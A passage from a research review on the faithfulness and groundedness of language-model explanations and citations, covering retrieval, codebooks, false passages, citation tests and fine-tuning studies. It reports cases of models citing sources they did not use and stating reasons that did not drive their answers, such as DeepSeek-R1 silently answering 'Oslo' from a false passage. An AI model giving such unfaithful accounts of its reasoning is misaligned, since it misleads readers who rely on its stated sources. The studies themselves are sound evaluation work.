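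One explanation in the paper cites nearly worthless evidence. A customer praises a restaurant's corn and mentions a late Monday visit. With the full prompt, Llama correctly calls the review genuine and cites a fake ratio of 0.1, or two fakes among the 20 most similar reviews. But 14 per cent of the database is labelled fake, so 20 reviews picked at random would contain 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 fakes on average, about as many as the search found. The model also treated the late Monday visit as a sign that the review was genuine, whereas with the light prompt it had dismissed the same detail and called the review fake. A moderator who saw only one of these explanations could find it convincing.

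### Why supplied text raises the scores

Adding text to the prompt almost always raises groundedness, because no claim can count as grounded without that text. In the German study, a program scored citations on whether they pointed to a place in the retrieved passages. The score rose from 0 to between 51 and 89 per cent, but Vollmer and colleagues point out that 0 was the only possible score without passages. The score is more useful for comparing models given the same text, such as GPT-5 at 89 per cent and Qwen at 51.

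Accuracy scores have a similar problem when the reference answers come from the supplied document, because the model can find those answers in its prompt. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score on such a test is unsurprising. The guideline dates from March 2021, so an answer that followed newer evidence or another country's guideline might lose marks for disagreeing with it.

The supplied text can also be the standard for judging whether a claim is invented. In the prescription study, 16 of the 42 errors made without added knowledge were drug interactions that do not appear in the package insert. A model with the insert in its prompt can avoid such errors by reporting only the interactions listed there.

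These gains still matter to a hospital that wants answers to agree with its guideline. But to find out whether the explanations are better in general, researchers would need reference answers from experts who had not worked from the supplied document, and graders who applied the same standard to explanations written with and without it.

### What a reader can check

When the prompt contains a document, readers can check the model's explanation against it. Vollmer and colleagues argue that this benefit will last even if better models no longer need the guideline to answer correctly.

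Checking that a quotation is genuine does not show that it supports the claim. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its score, which counts any quotation that appears word for word in the source. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, also has a language model judge whether the cited record supports the claim. A real record may not do so if, for example, it concerns the wrong period of the patient's illness.

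A reader can't tell from the citations whether the search missed a rule, such as the exception for first-time offenders, or whether the cited rule determined the answer.

Many readers don't check the references at all. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They hovered over at most about 22 per cent of the references and clicked on about 12 per cent, and their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but most participants in *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) did not open the sources either.

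Citations can nevertheless make an answer more convincing. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the researchers picked the citations at random from earlier questions. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust, perhaps because they were already doubtful. Misplaced trust is a particular risk in medicine. In the Yale study, fewer than half of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant. Lay readers who rate an explanation with citations as more plausible may be responding to the presence of the citations rather than to what the sources contain.

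## Does the model decide by the knowledge it cites?

Language models usually follow text in the prompt when it plainly states a fact, even a false one. They apply written rules less consistently. A citation in an answer is weak evidence that the model used the source. In most of the experiments behind these findings, researchers change the supplied text, run the model again and check whether the answer or the citation changes.

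### A codebook for political events

Political scientists turn news reports into data with a codebook, an expert-written list of categories with definitions and rules for difficult cases. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models with a codebook in the prompt: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 1,033 test items was a news text with a marked source and target. The model had to classify what the source did to the target into one of 15 categories, such as AGREE, AID, THREATEN and PROTEST.

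In one text, the activist Salaheddine Sidhoum stages a hunger strike against abuses by Algerian security forces. The right category depends on how far the action has gone:

- If Sidhoum staged the hunger strike, the protest took place, so the category is PROTEST.
- If Sidhoum announced that a hunger strike would begin, there have only been words so far, so it is THREATEN.
- If Sidhoum ended the hunger strike after negotiations, it is YIELD, which counts as cooperation.

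A model that matched "hunger strike" to the nearest category name would answer PROTEST all three times. Another rule gives physical conflict priority over verbal conflict, so a demand made by marching is labeled PROTEST, not REQUEST.

The researchers compared three versions of the codebook. The table gives the four models' average macro-F1 in per cent. Macro-F1 is the mean of the categories' F1 scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The first two columns group the 15 categories into broader classes.

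| Codebook in the prompt | 2 classes | 4 classes | 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 89.3 | 59.7 | 45.7 |
| Compact: adds short definitions and broad groupings | 90.6 | 78.2 | 57.4 |
| Enriched: adds examples and rules for difficult cases | 91.4 | 80.8 | 63.3 |

The models could tell conflict from cooperation without a codebook, but needed one for finer distinctions. On the 15 categories, every model did best with the enriched codebook. The models did better with its full text than with only the relevant parts retrieved, which gave 58.8. An older system, which scored 82.4, turns the codebook into hand-written statements and scores how well the news text supports each one. A program, rather than the model, then applies the rules in the right order through a fixed decision tree.

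### Changing the codebook but not its rules

A higher score doesn't show that a model follows the rules, so He and colleagues measured rule adherence separately on 312 of the items. They made three changes to the codebook, each of which leaves one correct answer:

- They reversed the order of the entries, which should change nothing.
- They replaced the category names with placeholders such as LABEL_1 and kept the definitions.
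- They swapped the names among the definitions. The definition of a protest now had the heading MOBILIZE, so the right answer for Sidhoum's hunger strike became MOBILIZE.

The table gives averages for the four models in per cent. The last two columns are F1 scores weighted by category size, so they are only roughly comparable with accuracy.

| Material in the prompt | Accuracy, original codebook | Answers changed by reversing the order | Score with placeholders | Score with swapped names |
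|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact codebook | 61.2 | 25.5 | 56.6 | 10.5 |
| Enriched codebook | 61.9 | 21.2 | 51.9 | 8.1 |
| One solved example per category, no definitions | 45.4 | 35.4 | 15.2 | 6.4 |

Reversing the order of entries in the enriched codebook changed about 66 of the 312 answers, but accuracy only moved from 61.9 to 62.5 per cent because the reversal corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. The models ran without random sampling, so the new order caused these changes. A test that deleted a rule from this codebook would have to allow for this much noise.

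The placeholder test is the best evidence that the models use the definitions. With meaningless names, both codebooks kept most of their score, while the prompt without definitions lost two-thirds.

The results with swapped names look much worse for the models. In one case, North Korea threatened to shell a Christmas tree. The codebook now listed threats under the name AID, but the model still answered THREATEN. However, the researchers renamed only the codebook entries. The general instructions still said that future cooperation is AGREE and gave "Label: THREATEN" as a sample output, so the prompt contradicted itself. A model that followed those instructions would fail the test. He and colleagues accept that the test can't separate the effect of familiar names from that of conflicting guidance, and a cleaner version would rename every mention. They also did not test human coders or any model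 larger than nine billion parameters.

### False and irrelevant passages

Models follow a stated fact more readily than a set of rules. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions from real users to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each question came with a correct passage, a false one written by GPT-4o mini, or an irrelevant one.

DeepSeek-R1 gave the passage's answer 70 per cent of the time when the passage was correct and 78 per cent when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance. When the passage was irrelevant, it answered that it did not know 94 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V3, the related model without reasoning training, were 69, 78 and 93 per cent, so reasoning did not make the model less likely to give a false passage's answer.

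A model's reasoning can mention a conflict between the prompt and the model's own knowledge even when its answer doesn't. One false passage stated that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the fact that Oslo lies far south of the circle, raised the possibility that the passage contained an error, and named the Saltfjellet mountains as nearer the true crossing. It then treated the question as being about the passage, and the model answered "Oslo" without a warning.

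Marjanović and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 recognises such conflicts and chooses the supplied text, but they support this with examples and don't report how often it happens. Responses to false passages averaged 219 tokens, compared with 199 for correct ones, so long objections like the one in the Oslo case are probably uncommon.

In the Oslo example, the stated reason is grounded and seems faithful, because the model's explanation attributes the answer to the passage and the answer does follow it. The answer is wrong because the passage is wrong. The same behaviour is useful when the law changes. If a model learned the old half-way rule for bail, the one-third rule in its prompt has to override it. Developers who want this have to keep errors out of the knowledge base, because the model will often follow those too.

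Wrong labels in solved examples have a similar effect. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 32 short texts labelled as positive or negative and asked it to label another. Its accuracy was 98 per cent when every label was correct, 94 with a quarter of them wrong, 74 with half, 30 with three-quarters and 6 with all of them wrong. The model reasoned longest when three-quarters were wrong, which made the examples most confusing. In one such case it settled on the rule that a text is positive if it contains an even number of the letter "e". A model trying to explain inconsistent examples can therefore produce a precise rule unrelated to the subject.

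### Citing a source after the fact

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for attaching a source to an answer that came from the model's weights. They define a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped to cause it. They derive two testable conditions from this definition. Changing the relevant information in the cited passage should change the statement or how the model arrives at it, and adding irrelevant text should not change the citation. Some systems' citations are unfaithful by design because the systems write the answer first and look up sources afterwards.

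In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the group's test of the irrelevant-text condition on Qwen2.5 7B. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

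The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9 per cent on one based on web pages. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards mainly for correct answers, did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control without the planted words, which casts doubt on one of the original results. Wallat's group had planted phrases in documents that the answer already cited for something else, and Command R+ cited 55 per cent of them. When Khan and Bhuyan repeated this test with Qwen, it cited 79 to 90 per cent of the documents with the planted words and all of them without. Because the test picks documents that the model cites anyway, a high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the same claim, the rate was 11 to 20 per cent.

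The two groups also tested passages that the answer had not cited, even though the model had judged them relevant or the search had ranked them as relevant. For these passages, the 14 per cent for Qwen is much lower than the 57 per cent for Command R+ on the same collection of questions. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared, and Command R+ chooses which documents to cite in a separate step before it writes the answer. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

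Khan and Bhuyan point out that after the edit, the claim's words really are in the cartoon passage, so a model told to answer from the passages could be said to obey by citing it. The test shows that a citation can depend on matching words, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the weights, since the model may have read the name in the passage about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage.

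An examination of Llama 3.1 8B's activations supports this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and gave it either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones made the model add a citation. The activations at "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, because they differ depending on whether the document also mentions Uganda. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less.

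The researchers could also change the citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. When they multiplied the outputs of the relevant parts of the model by 1.2, more than 90 per cent of missing citations appeared. Choosing an answer and deciding to cite therefore seem to be partly separate processes. But a matching name is also a good sign that a document is relevant, so a model that cites a document because of a matching name may still have taken its answer from it.

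### Editing the cited fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the other condition, by changing the relevant information itself. Their method needs an answer that contains a value, usually a date, that also appears in the retrieved passages:

1. The model answers a question with five passages in its prompt.
2. The researchers replace the date everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
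3. The model answers again. If it gives the false date, the researchers conclude that it used the passages. If it repeats the original date, they conclude that it used its weights.

The test covered Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and Llama 3.1 8B. The share of answers that came from the weights rose from 1.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen model (half a billion parameters) to 13.3 per cent for the largest (14 billion), and was 15.7 per cent for Llama. Larger models presumably remember more dates. An earlier version of the test, which left the titles unedited, gave about twice these rates.

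The results also depend on how false the new date is. The table gives the percentage of answers that kept the original date.

| Distance of the false date from the true one | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

Both models answered from their weights more often when the passage was less believable. The test therefore measures whether a passage can override the weights when the two conflict. It can't show where an answer came from when they agree, which is the usual case. A model might recall a date without using the passage and still change its answer when the passage contradicts it, so the true share of answers from the weights could be higher than these figures.

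In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of the answers from the weights included a citation, about the same share as for the other answers. None of the cited passages contained the date in the answer, because the edit had removed it.

In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5 14B reported the passage's date, gave the date it had learned and wrote that the source seemed to be wrong. The smaller Qwen models did this once in total, and Llama did it five times. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Such answers are much more useful to a reader than DeepSeek-R1's unqualified "Oslo".

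The same method would work on a rule. A tester could change "one-third" to "one-quarter" in the prompt's copy of section 479, then ask about a first-time offender who has served ten months and faces a maximum sentence of three years. The altered threshold is nine months, so a model that decides by the supplied text should order release, while one that decides by either real version of the rule should not, since those thresholds are twelve and eighteen months. These studies altered facts, labels and category names, so they don't show how often models would follow an altered legal or medical rule.

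### Can a checker or the model itself tell?

Developers often check citations with an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues found that this check did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the model's weights or from the passages. On Qwen2.5 7B, it gave answers from the weights a higher average support score (0.33) than answers from the passages (0.21).

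They argue that no such check can work, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is convincing for ordinary use, where the passage and the weights agree and a checker has nothing to find. But it doesn't explain their own result, where every cited passage contained the wrong date or no date and the entailment model missed the mismatch. For Qwen2.5 7B, searching the cited passage for the answer's date would have caught all 35 answers from the weights and wrongly flagged only about 4 per cent of the other answers with citations.

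Abbas and colleagues got the best results by comparing how likely the model was to produce the disputed date with and without the passages. The comparison was still not accurate enough to flag individual answers, because it measures what the model had learned rather than what it used to answer.

Another option is to ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer simple factual questions with a one-sentence document in the prompt, then asked each model whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. When the document said that the capital of France is Paris, the models reported the document as the source, and when it was about something else, they reported their own knowledge.

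To find out how the models produce these reports, the researchers edited the stored activations after the answer but before the question about its source. Removing or replacing the document never changed a report, so the models were not rechecking it. Copying in the activations for the question and answer from a run with a different document changed the report every time, even though the wording was the same. The report therefore depends on something the model stores while answering.

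This makes such reports more than after-the-fact guesses, but it doesn't make them reliable. Afendulev and colleagues can't tell whether the stored information means that the model used the document or only that a suitable document was available. A model that knows France's capital and also reads it in the prompt names the document as its source, though it might have answered "Paris" without it. The researchers also kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report, so their success rates don't measure how often reports are right.

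Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, propose that models cite their own memory. When the passages are not enough, the model writes out what it remembers as a reference and gives a confidence score. A reader would then at least know which statements have no document behind them. They judge the scores by how closely stated confidence matches the share of these references that are correct. If references with a confidence of 0.8 are right 60 per cent of the time, the error is 0.2. However, their measure of citation faithfulness actually measures groundedness, so a model could score well on it and still label a remembered fact as coming from a passage.

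### Asking for more faithful reasoning

If a model's reasoning doesn't determine its answer, a developer might try to fix this with a better prompt. Basu and Chakraborty tested two prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2, which had to label 100 short texts as positive or negative. They measured necessity, the share of reasoning steps whose removal changes the answer.

One prompt told the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote more steps than with the standard prompt (17.6 on average, compared with 12.3), but its answers depended on them only slightly more (necessity was 15.4 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent).

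The other prompt asked the model to go through the main signs of sentiment one by one. Necessity rose from 11.9 to 20.6 per cent, but accuracy fell from 95 to 76 per cent. The higher necessity may be a side effect of the worse answers, because a model that is less confident in an answer changes it more easily when a step is removed.

The evidence is too thin to support Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that faithfulness depends on the model and not on the prompt. It comes from one model, one easy task and 100 texts, and the standard prompt's necessity score varied from 14.1 per cent in one test to 11.9 in the other and 10.8 on a larger sample of the same task. The first prompt's gain of 1.3 points is well within this noise, but the second's gain of 8.7 points exceeds the researchers' own threshold of five. The first prompt also raised their combined score, which is necessity multiplied by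 one minus sufficiency (the share of steps that are enough on their own). Sufficiency fell from 96 to 89 per cent, so the score rose from 0.141 × 0.04 = 0.006 to 0.154 × 0.11 = 0.017. Both values are close to zero, but the prompt did have some effect.

In the same paper, necessity varied widely with the input. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it was 8 per cent on artificial reviews with a single clue and 28 per cent on reviews with conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For Nemotron-Ultra, it was 6 per cent on sentiment and 89 per cent on mathematics. It also varied widely between models, with o4-mini scoring 88 per cent on the sentiment task. The test shows only that two simple instructions failed to make one model's reasoning much more faithful. Neither supplied any domain knowledge, so the test doesn't show what a rulebook in the prompt would do.

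### Explanations in worked examples

Developers can also put explanations in the prompt as part of solved examples. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compared explanations from different sources on six tests, which covered common sense, inference, sarcasm, causal judgment, logic and school mathematics. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B, and each prompt contained six solved examples.

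Average accuracy over the six tests was 68.6 per cent without explanations, 70.6 per cent with the model's own explanations, 77.0 per cent with GPT-4o mini's and 75.6 per cent with o3-mini's. Most of the gain came from the sarcasm and logic tests. Explanations written by people, available for two tests, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on common sense and raised it by 0.2 points on inference.

The researchers then checked whether examples with more faithful explanations work better. They scored each model's own explanations with two automatic measures. Measure A averages three checks, including whether the model's answer changes when someone rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. Measure B uses only that kind of check. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking examples at random.

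| Examples in the prompt | Five other tests | Mathematics | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most faithful by measure A | −0.3 | +7.3 | +1.0 |
| Most faithful by measure B | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Least faithful by measure A | −3.2 | −4.8 | −3.5 |
| Least faithful by measure B | +2.8 | −38.3 | −4.1 |

The most faithful examples raised scores by about one point overall. When measure A was used to judge faithfulness, the whole gain came from mathematics, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B, which improved by 35 points. With measure B, Llama gained 37 points on mathematics, while Mistral lost about 41. Outside mathematics, the least faithful examples by measure B led to higher scores than the most faithful ones.

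The content of the explanations still matters. When the researchers attached explanations to the wrong examples from the same test, accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on average, depending on who wrote the explanations.

The design limits what these results can show about faithfulness. The examples were questions the model had first got wrong, and the researchers had it write new explanations after giving it the right answers, so those explanations can't describe how it reached its original answers. Explanations score well on both measures mainly by swaying the model when they are in its prompt, so the experiment is closer to a test of whether persuasive explanations make good examples.

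## What does fine-tuning do to a model's stated reasons?

Fine-tuning tends to make a model's explanations worse when the training examples contain only answers, and better when they contain well-written explanations. On bar exam questions, training on answers alone cut the share of right answers that a small model could explain acceptably from 98 to 70 per cent. Another small model, trained on about 300 reports on machine faults, made far fewer unsupported claims than it had when given detailed instructions in its prompt. Training on good explanations makes a model's own explanations more plausible or better grounded, but there is much less evidence that it makes them faithful.

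### Training on answers alone

Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models*, adapted three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to medicine, law and astronomy. They compared continued pretraining on domain documents, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on questions with correct answers, and continued pretraining followed by SFT. They appended each answer option to the question and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If that answer was right, they asked the model to explain it, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the explanation was correct and logical.

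The paper gives both scores as percentages of all the questions, so a model can gain on explanations just by getting more answers right. Dividing one score by the other removes this effect. The original Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3 per cent of the 117 bar exam questions correctly, and gave an accepted explanation as well for 38.5 per cent. The share of its right answers that it could explain was therefore

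38.5 / 39.3 = 98 per cent

or 45 answers out of 46. After SFT it was

26.5 / 37.6 = 70 per cent

or 31 out of 44. The number of right answers hardly changed, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the damage. The table gives the same calculation for every subject and training method, including the paper's own method, RLAG.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | Law | Astronomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 98 | 97 |
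| Continued pretraining | 87 | 78 | 95 |
| SFT | 84 | 70 | 76 |
| Continued pretraining, then SFT | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| RLAG | 93 | 86 | 88 |

In medicine, SFT raised accuracy from 27.6 to 32.2 per cent but lowered the share of right answers that the model could explain. Nie and colleagues think that SFT teaches links between questions and answers without the reasoning behind them. Training on answers without explanations may also have made the model less likely to write explanations.

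How much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) appears to harm explanations depends on which model judges them. Nie and colleagues also used Grok-3 as a judge. After SFT, it accepted 34 of Llama's 44 bar exam explanations, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted 31. The judges disagreed far more about Qwen2 7B. Before SFT, both accepted 38 of its 40 explanations. Afterwards, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 23 of 37 and Grok-3 accepted 36.

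The medical accuracies are also close to chance. The medical questions that the paper prints have five options, so guessing would score about 20 per cent. The three original models scored 25.8 to 27.6 per cent, and the best trained model 34.8. Suppose the original Llama knew the answer to a share K of the questions and guessed the rest. Then

K + 0.2(1 − K) = 0.276

which gives K = 0.095. About two-thirds of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, yet GPT-4 Turbo accepted its explanations for 95 per cent of them. The judge may have been lenient, but the way of scoring answers probably also hid much of what the model knew. In the Yale study, Llama 3.1 8B got 53.9 per cent on medical benchmarks without any retrieved text.

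### Training on answers that passages produce

Reinforcement learning from augmented generation (RLAG) uses the prompt route to make training material for the weights. It repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a batch of training questions twice, once with retrieved passages in its prompt and once without.
2. Where the two answers differ, the method treats the one with passages as better.
3. Training adjusts the weights to favour the better answers over the others and to make the passages themselves more probable.
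4. The updated model answers the next batch.

The official answers to the training questions play no part in this. For each question, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ)

where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The scores are

r_w = β_z Σ log P(z) / |z| + β log P(y_w | x, Z) / |y_w|

r_l = β log P(y_l | x) / |y_l|

Here x is the question, Z is the set of passages z, y_w is the answer with passages and y_l is the answer without them. Vertical bars denote the length of a text, γ is the margin by which r_w should exceed r_l, and β and β_z set the weight of each part. The sum over the passages amounts to continued pretraining on only the text relevant to the question. When the two answers agree, the method sets β to zero and only this sum remains. Nie and colleagues also capped the answer terms, because without a cap the model's accuracy and explanations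 in medicine and law got much worse.

RLAG gave Llama its highest accuracy in all three subjects and kept more of its explanations than SFT did. But the original model explained a larger share of its right answers than the RLAG model did. On the bar exam, the RLAG model had three more right answers than the original but three fewer accepted explanations. RLAG also took 34 hours of GPU time for medicine, compared with 6 for SFT.

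The researchers also tried a version that used the official right answer instead of the answer the model had given with passages. In medicine, accuracy fell only from 34.8 to 31.0 per cent, but the model could explain just 14 per cent of its right answers. Some of its explanations no longer agreed with those answers. After picking the right cause of a traveller's malaria, it explained that it could not provide a diagnosis, and in another case it denied that the right answer was among the options. In law, accuracy fell further, from 41.9 to 35.0 per cent, but the model could still explain 83 per cent of its right answers, compared with 86 per cent under ordinary RLAG. In astronomy, the share it could explain rose from 88 to 95 per cent, so the failure to explain right answers may depend on the subject or the training settings.

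The test may have caused some of these contradictions. The program worked out the answer from the probabilities of the options, then presented it to the model as its own earlier reply. If the model had written its own answer, it might have chosen differently. Nie and colleagues also did not test the original models with passages in the prompt, so their study doesn't show whether RLAG's explanations are as good as those a model gives with the documents in its prompt.

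### Training on written reports

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, compared training on explanations with prompting for them. They worked on ball bearings, whose faults engineers diagnose from vibration. A small neural network reads 16 milliseconds of vibration and classifies the bearing as healthy, damaged on the outer ring or damaged on the inner ring. It also estimates the characteristic frequency, which for a damaged bearing is the rate at which the balls pass over the damaged spot. Engineers can calculate the true value for an outer-ring fault:

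f = (n / 2) × f_r × (1 − (d / D) cos α)

Here n is the number of balls, f_r is the number of shaft rotations per second, d is the diameter of a ball, D is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls, and α is the angle at which the balls touch the ring. For the bearing in the test, f is 76.32 hertz.

The network outputs a record with the diagnosis, a confidence score, the estimated and theoretical frequencies, and statistics on the impacts in the signal. Qwen2.5 7B turns this record into a report that explains the diagnosis to maintenance staff and recommends what to do.

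Chen and colleagues collected 498 records to train and test Qwen. About a tenth came from cases that the network had misdiagnosed, so that Qwen would learn to express doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a report on each record, following a prompt with eight rules. The prompt fixed the report's structure, required exact figures from the record and prohibited claims that went beyond the record. The researchers held back 200 of the reports for testing. Fine-tuning Qwen with QLoRA took six minutes on one graphics card.

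They compared the result with the original Qwen under three prompts. The table gives the percentage of the 200 reports in each category.

| Set-up | Unsupported claim | Invented quantity | Recommendation fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 18 | 10 | 26 |
| Eight rules | 12 | 6 | 54 |
| Eight rules and one example report | 10 | 4 | 76 |
| Fine-tuned, short prompt | 2 | 0 | 96 |

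The best prompt left errors in 20 reports and fine-tuning in 4, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Every set-up copied the figures in the record correctly, so the errors were claims the model had added, such as estimates of a bearing's remaining life. In one case the network had found an outer-ring fault and estimated its frequency at 74.63 hertz. With the eight rules in its prompt, the original Qwen attributed the impacts to a defect, although healthy bearings also produce some impacts. The fine-tuned model wrote that the frequency was within 1.69 hertz of the theoretical value, and described the impacts without naming a cause.

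Three specialists in vibration analysis and machine maintenance then rated 100 pairs of reports without knowing which model had written which. For technical accuracy, they gave the fine-tuned model 4.50 out of 5 and the model prompted with eight rules 3.54. The scores were 4.51 and 3.64 for readability, and 4.48 and 3.83 for the usefulness of the recommendations. The prompted model often recommended more checks even when the evidence was already strong. The specialists did not rate reports written with the prompt that included an example report, which had done better on recommendations.

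In this study, fine-tuning worked better than instructions for this small model. That doesn't show that instructions fail in general, because Claude wrote the training reports with the same eight rules in its prompt. Fine-tuning in effect taught Qwen to behave like a stronger, well-prompted model, and Chen and colleagues did not include Claude in the comparison. The test records came from the same data set as the training records, with one shaft speed and the same three diagnoses. Reports on a new kind of fault would be a harder test.

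### Explaining a diagnosis that another model made

Qwen did not make the diagnoses it explained, so Chen's results measure the groundedness and plausibility of its explanations. A report can match the record exactly without explaining how the network reached the diagnosis.

A report might support a diagnosis of an outer-ring fault by citing the matching frequency. The network produces its diagnosis and its frequency estimate in separate output layers, so the estimate doesn't determine the diagnosis. The network's accuracy was 98.54 per cent when trained without the frequency output and 98.68 per cent when trained with it. The frequency is a useful check on the diagnosis, but it would be wrong to present it as the network's reason.

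The check can also fail. In one test run, the network classified 178 inner-ring faults as healthy. For most of the misclassified inner-ring faults, the frequency estimate was near the shaft's rotation rate, the value the researchers had trained the network to give for healthy bearings. A report on such a case could be fully grounded in the record and still describe a damaged bearing as healthy.

### Diagnoses from hospital notes

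Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, used LoRA to train four models with 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and the medical model Med42, on 17,057 hospital notes about 12 diseases. Each model learned both to diagnose and to explain. Each training note came with the diagnosis and the findings that support it under published criteria, such as those of the American Diabetes Association. The researchers removed some of the evidence from half of the notes and trained the models to call these diagnoses uncertain and explain why. Language models did most of the annotation, and medical experts checked the altered notes.

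Before fine-tuning, the share of diagnostic explanations that were correct ranged from 44.6 per cent for Med42 to 56.3 per cent for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Fine-tuning raised these two scores to about 64 and 71 per cent, relative gains of 43.8 and 25.3 per cent. Physicians also rated the explanations of two of the models on 100 notes. The models mostly scored 2 to 3 out of 5 for correctness before fine-tuning and 3 to 4 afterwards. A score of 5 meant that a model gave more than 80 per cent of the reference explanations, so the ratings measure how closely it followed the annotated criteria.

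The models' explanations were correct more often than their diagnoses. The original Med42, for example, named the right disease for only 21.8 per cent of the notes, but 44.6 per cent of its explanations were correct. It must often have listed findings that support the right disease while naming the wrong one, so a high explanation score doesn't show that the explanation agrees with the diagnosis.

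Fine-tuning also helped with six diseases that were not in the training notes. The models named the right disease in 26 to 29 per cent of cases, a relative improvement of 28 to 42 per cent. MINT, which learned only from ranked lists of diseases, got worse at diseases it had not trained on. Practice at matching findings to written criteria may transfer better to new diseases than learning from ranked lists, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

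A small comparison tested fine-tuned models against five commercial models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, that received the diagnosis and its criteria in the prompt. The commercial models had to decide whether a published case report contained enough evidence for the diagnosis, and they were right 45 to 65 per cent of the time on one set of 20 reports. The fine-tuned models scored 80 to 90 per cent across this set and another of 15 reports. However, the fine-tuned models had been trained on thousands of notes in which any unmet criterion made the diagnosis uncertain, while the commercial models had to apply that strict standard from the prompt alone. The commercial models are also old by now, so newer ones may follow the criteria better.

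Zhou and colleagues then had clinicians work with the fine-tuned Llama on 200 notes. The clinicians gave the model their own diagnoses and saw its output before deciding. One group's explanations became 14.6 per cent more accurate, but their diagnoses hardly improved. As in the bearing study, the model's explanations were useful for a diagnosis that someone else had made.

### Learning the flaws of the training texts

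*Multi-perspective Analysis of Large Language Model Domain Specialization* (Noro, 2025) compares fine-tuning and prompting on the task of writing the procedures an auditor would follow for a given risk in a company's accounts. These procedures set out an expert's reasoning in prose, though they do not explain a prediction. The data were 8,350 risks from Japanese audit reports, each paired with the auditor's response. Noro either fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on most of these pairs or gave them up to 20 pairs as examples in the prompt, then tested them on 607 new risks.

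GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o judged the texts. Fine-tuning and prompting both improved on the original models. Fine-tuned models gained more in relevance (how well the procedures address the stated risk), while prompted models gained more in specificity (how clear and precise the procedures are). The fine-tuned models were better at picking the right issues but tended to leave the details vague.

Fine-tuning did worse on two other sets of questions, one from consumers about milk and the other about medicine from online platforms. The table gives scores out of 5 for Qwen2 7B.

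| | Milk: specificity | Milk: relevance | Medicine: specificity | Medicine: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.26 | 4.32 | 4.81 | 4.55 |
| 20 similar examples in the prompt | 4.59 | 4.56 | 4.82 | 4.58 |
| Fine-tuned | 3.42 | 3.61 | 3.06 | 3.47 |

On the milk questions, the reference answers scored lower on these measures than the original model's answers, so fine-tuning on them taught the model to write worse. Noro reduced the damage by training a LoRA update on the base model and adding it to the weights of the chat version. The specificity score on the milk questions was then 4.21.

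The bearing reports and the audit texts therefore fit the same explanation. A fine-tuned model learns to write like its examples, so its writing improves when the examples are better than what it would otherwise have written. Before training on past decisions, developers should check whether the reasons in them are good. Many court orders, for example, give their reasons in a few stock phrases.

### What training on a reason rewards

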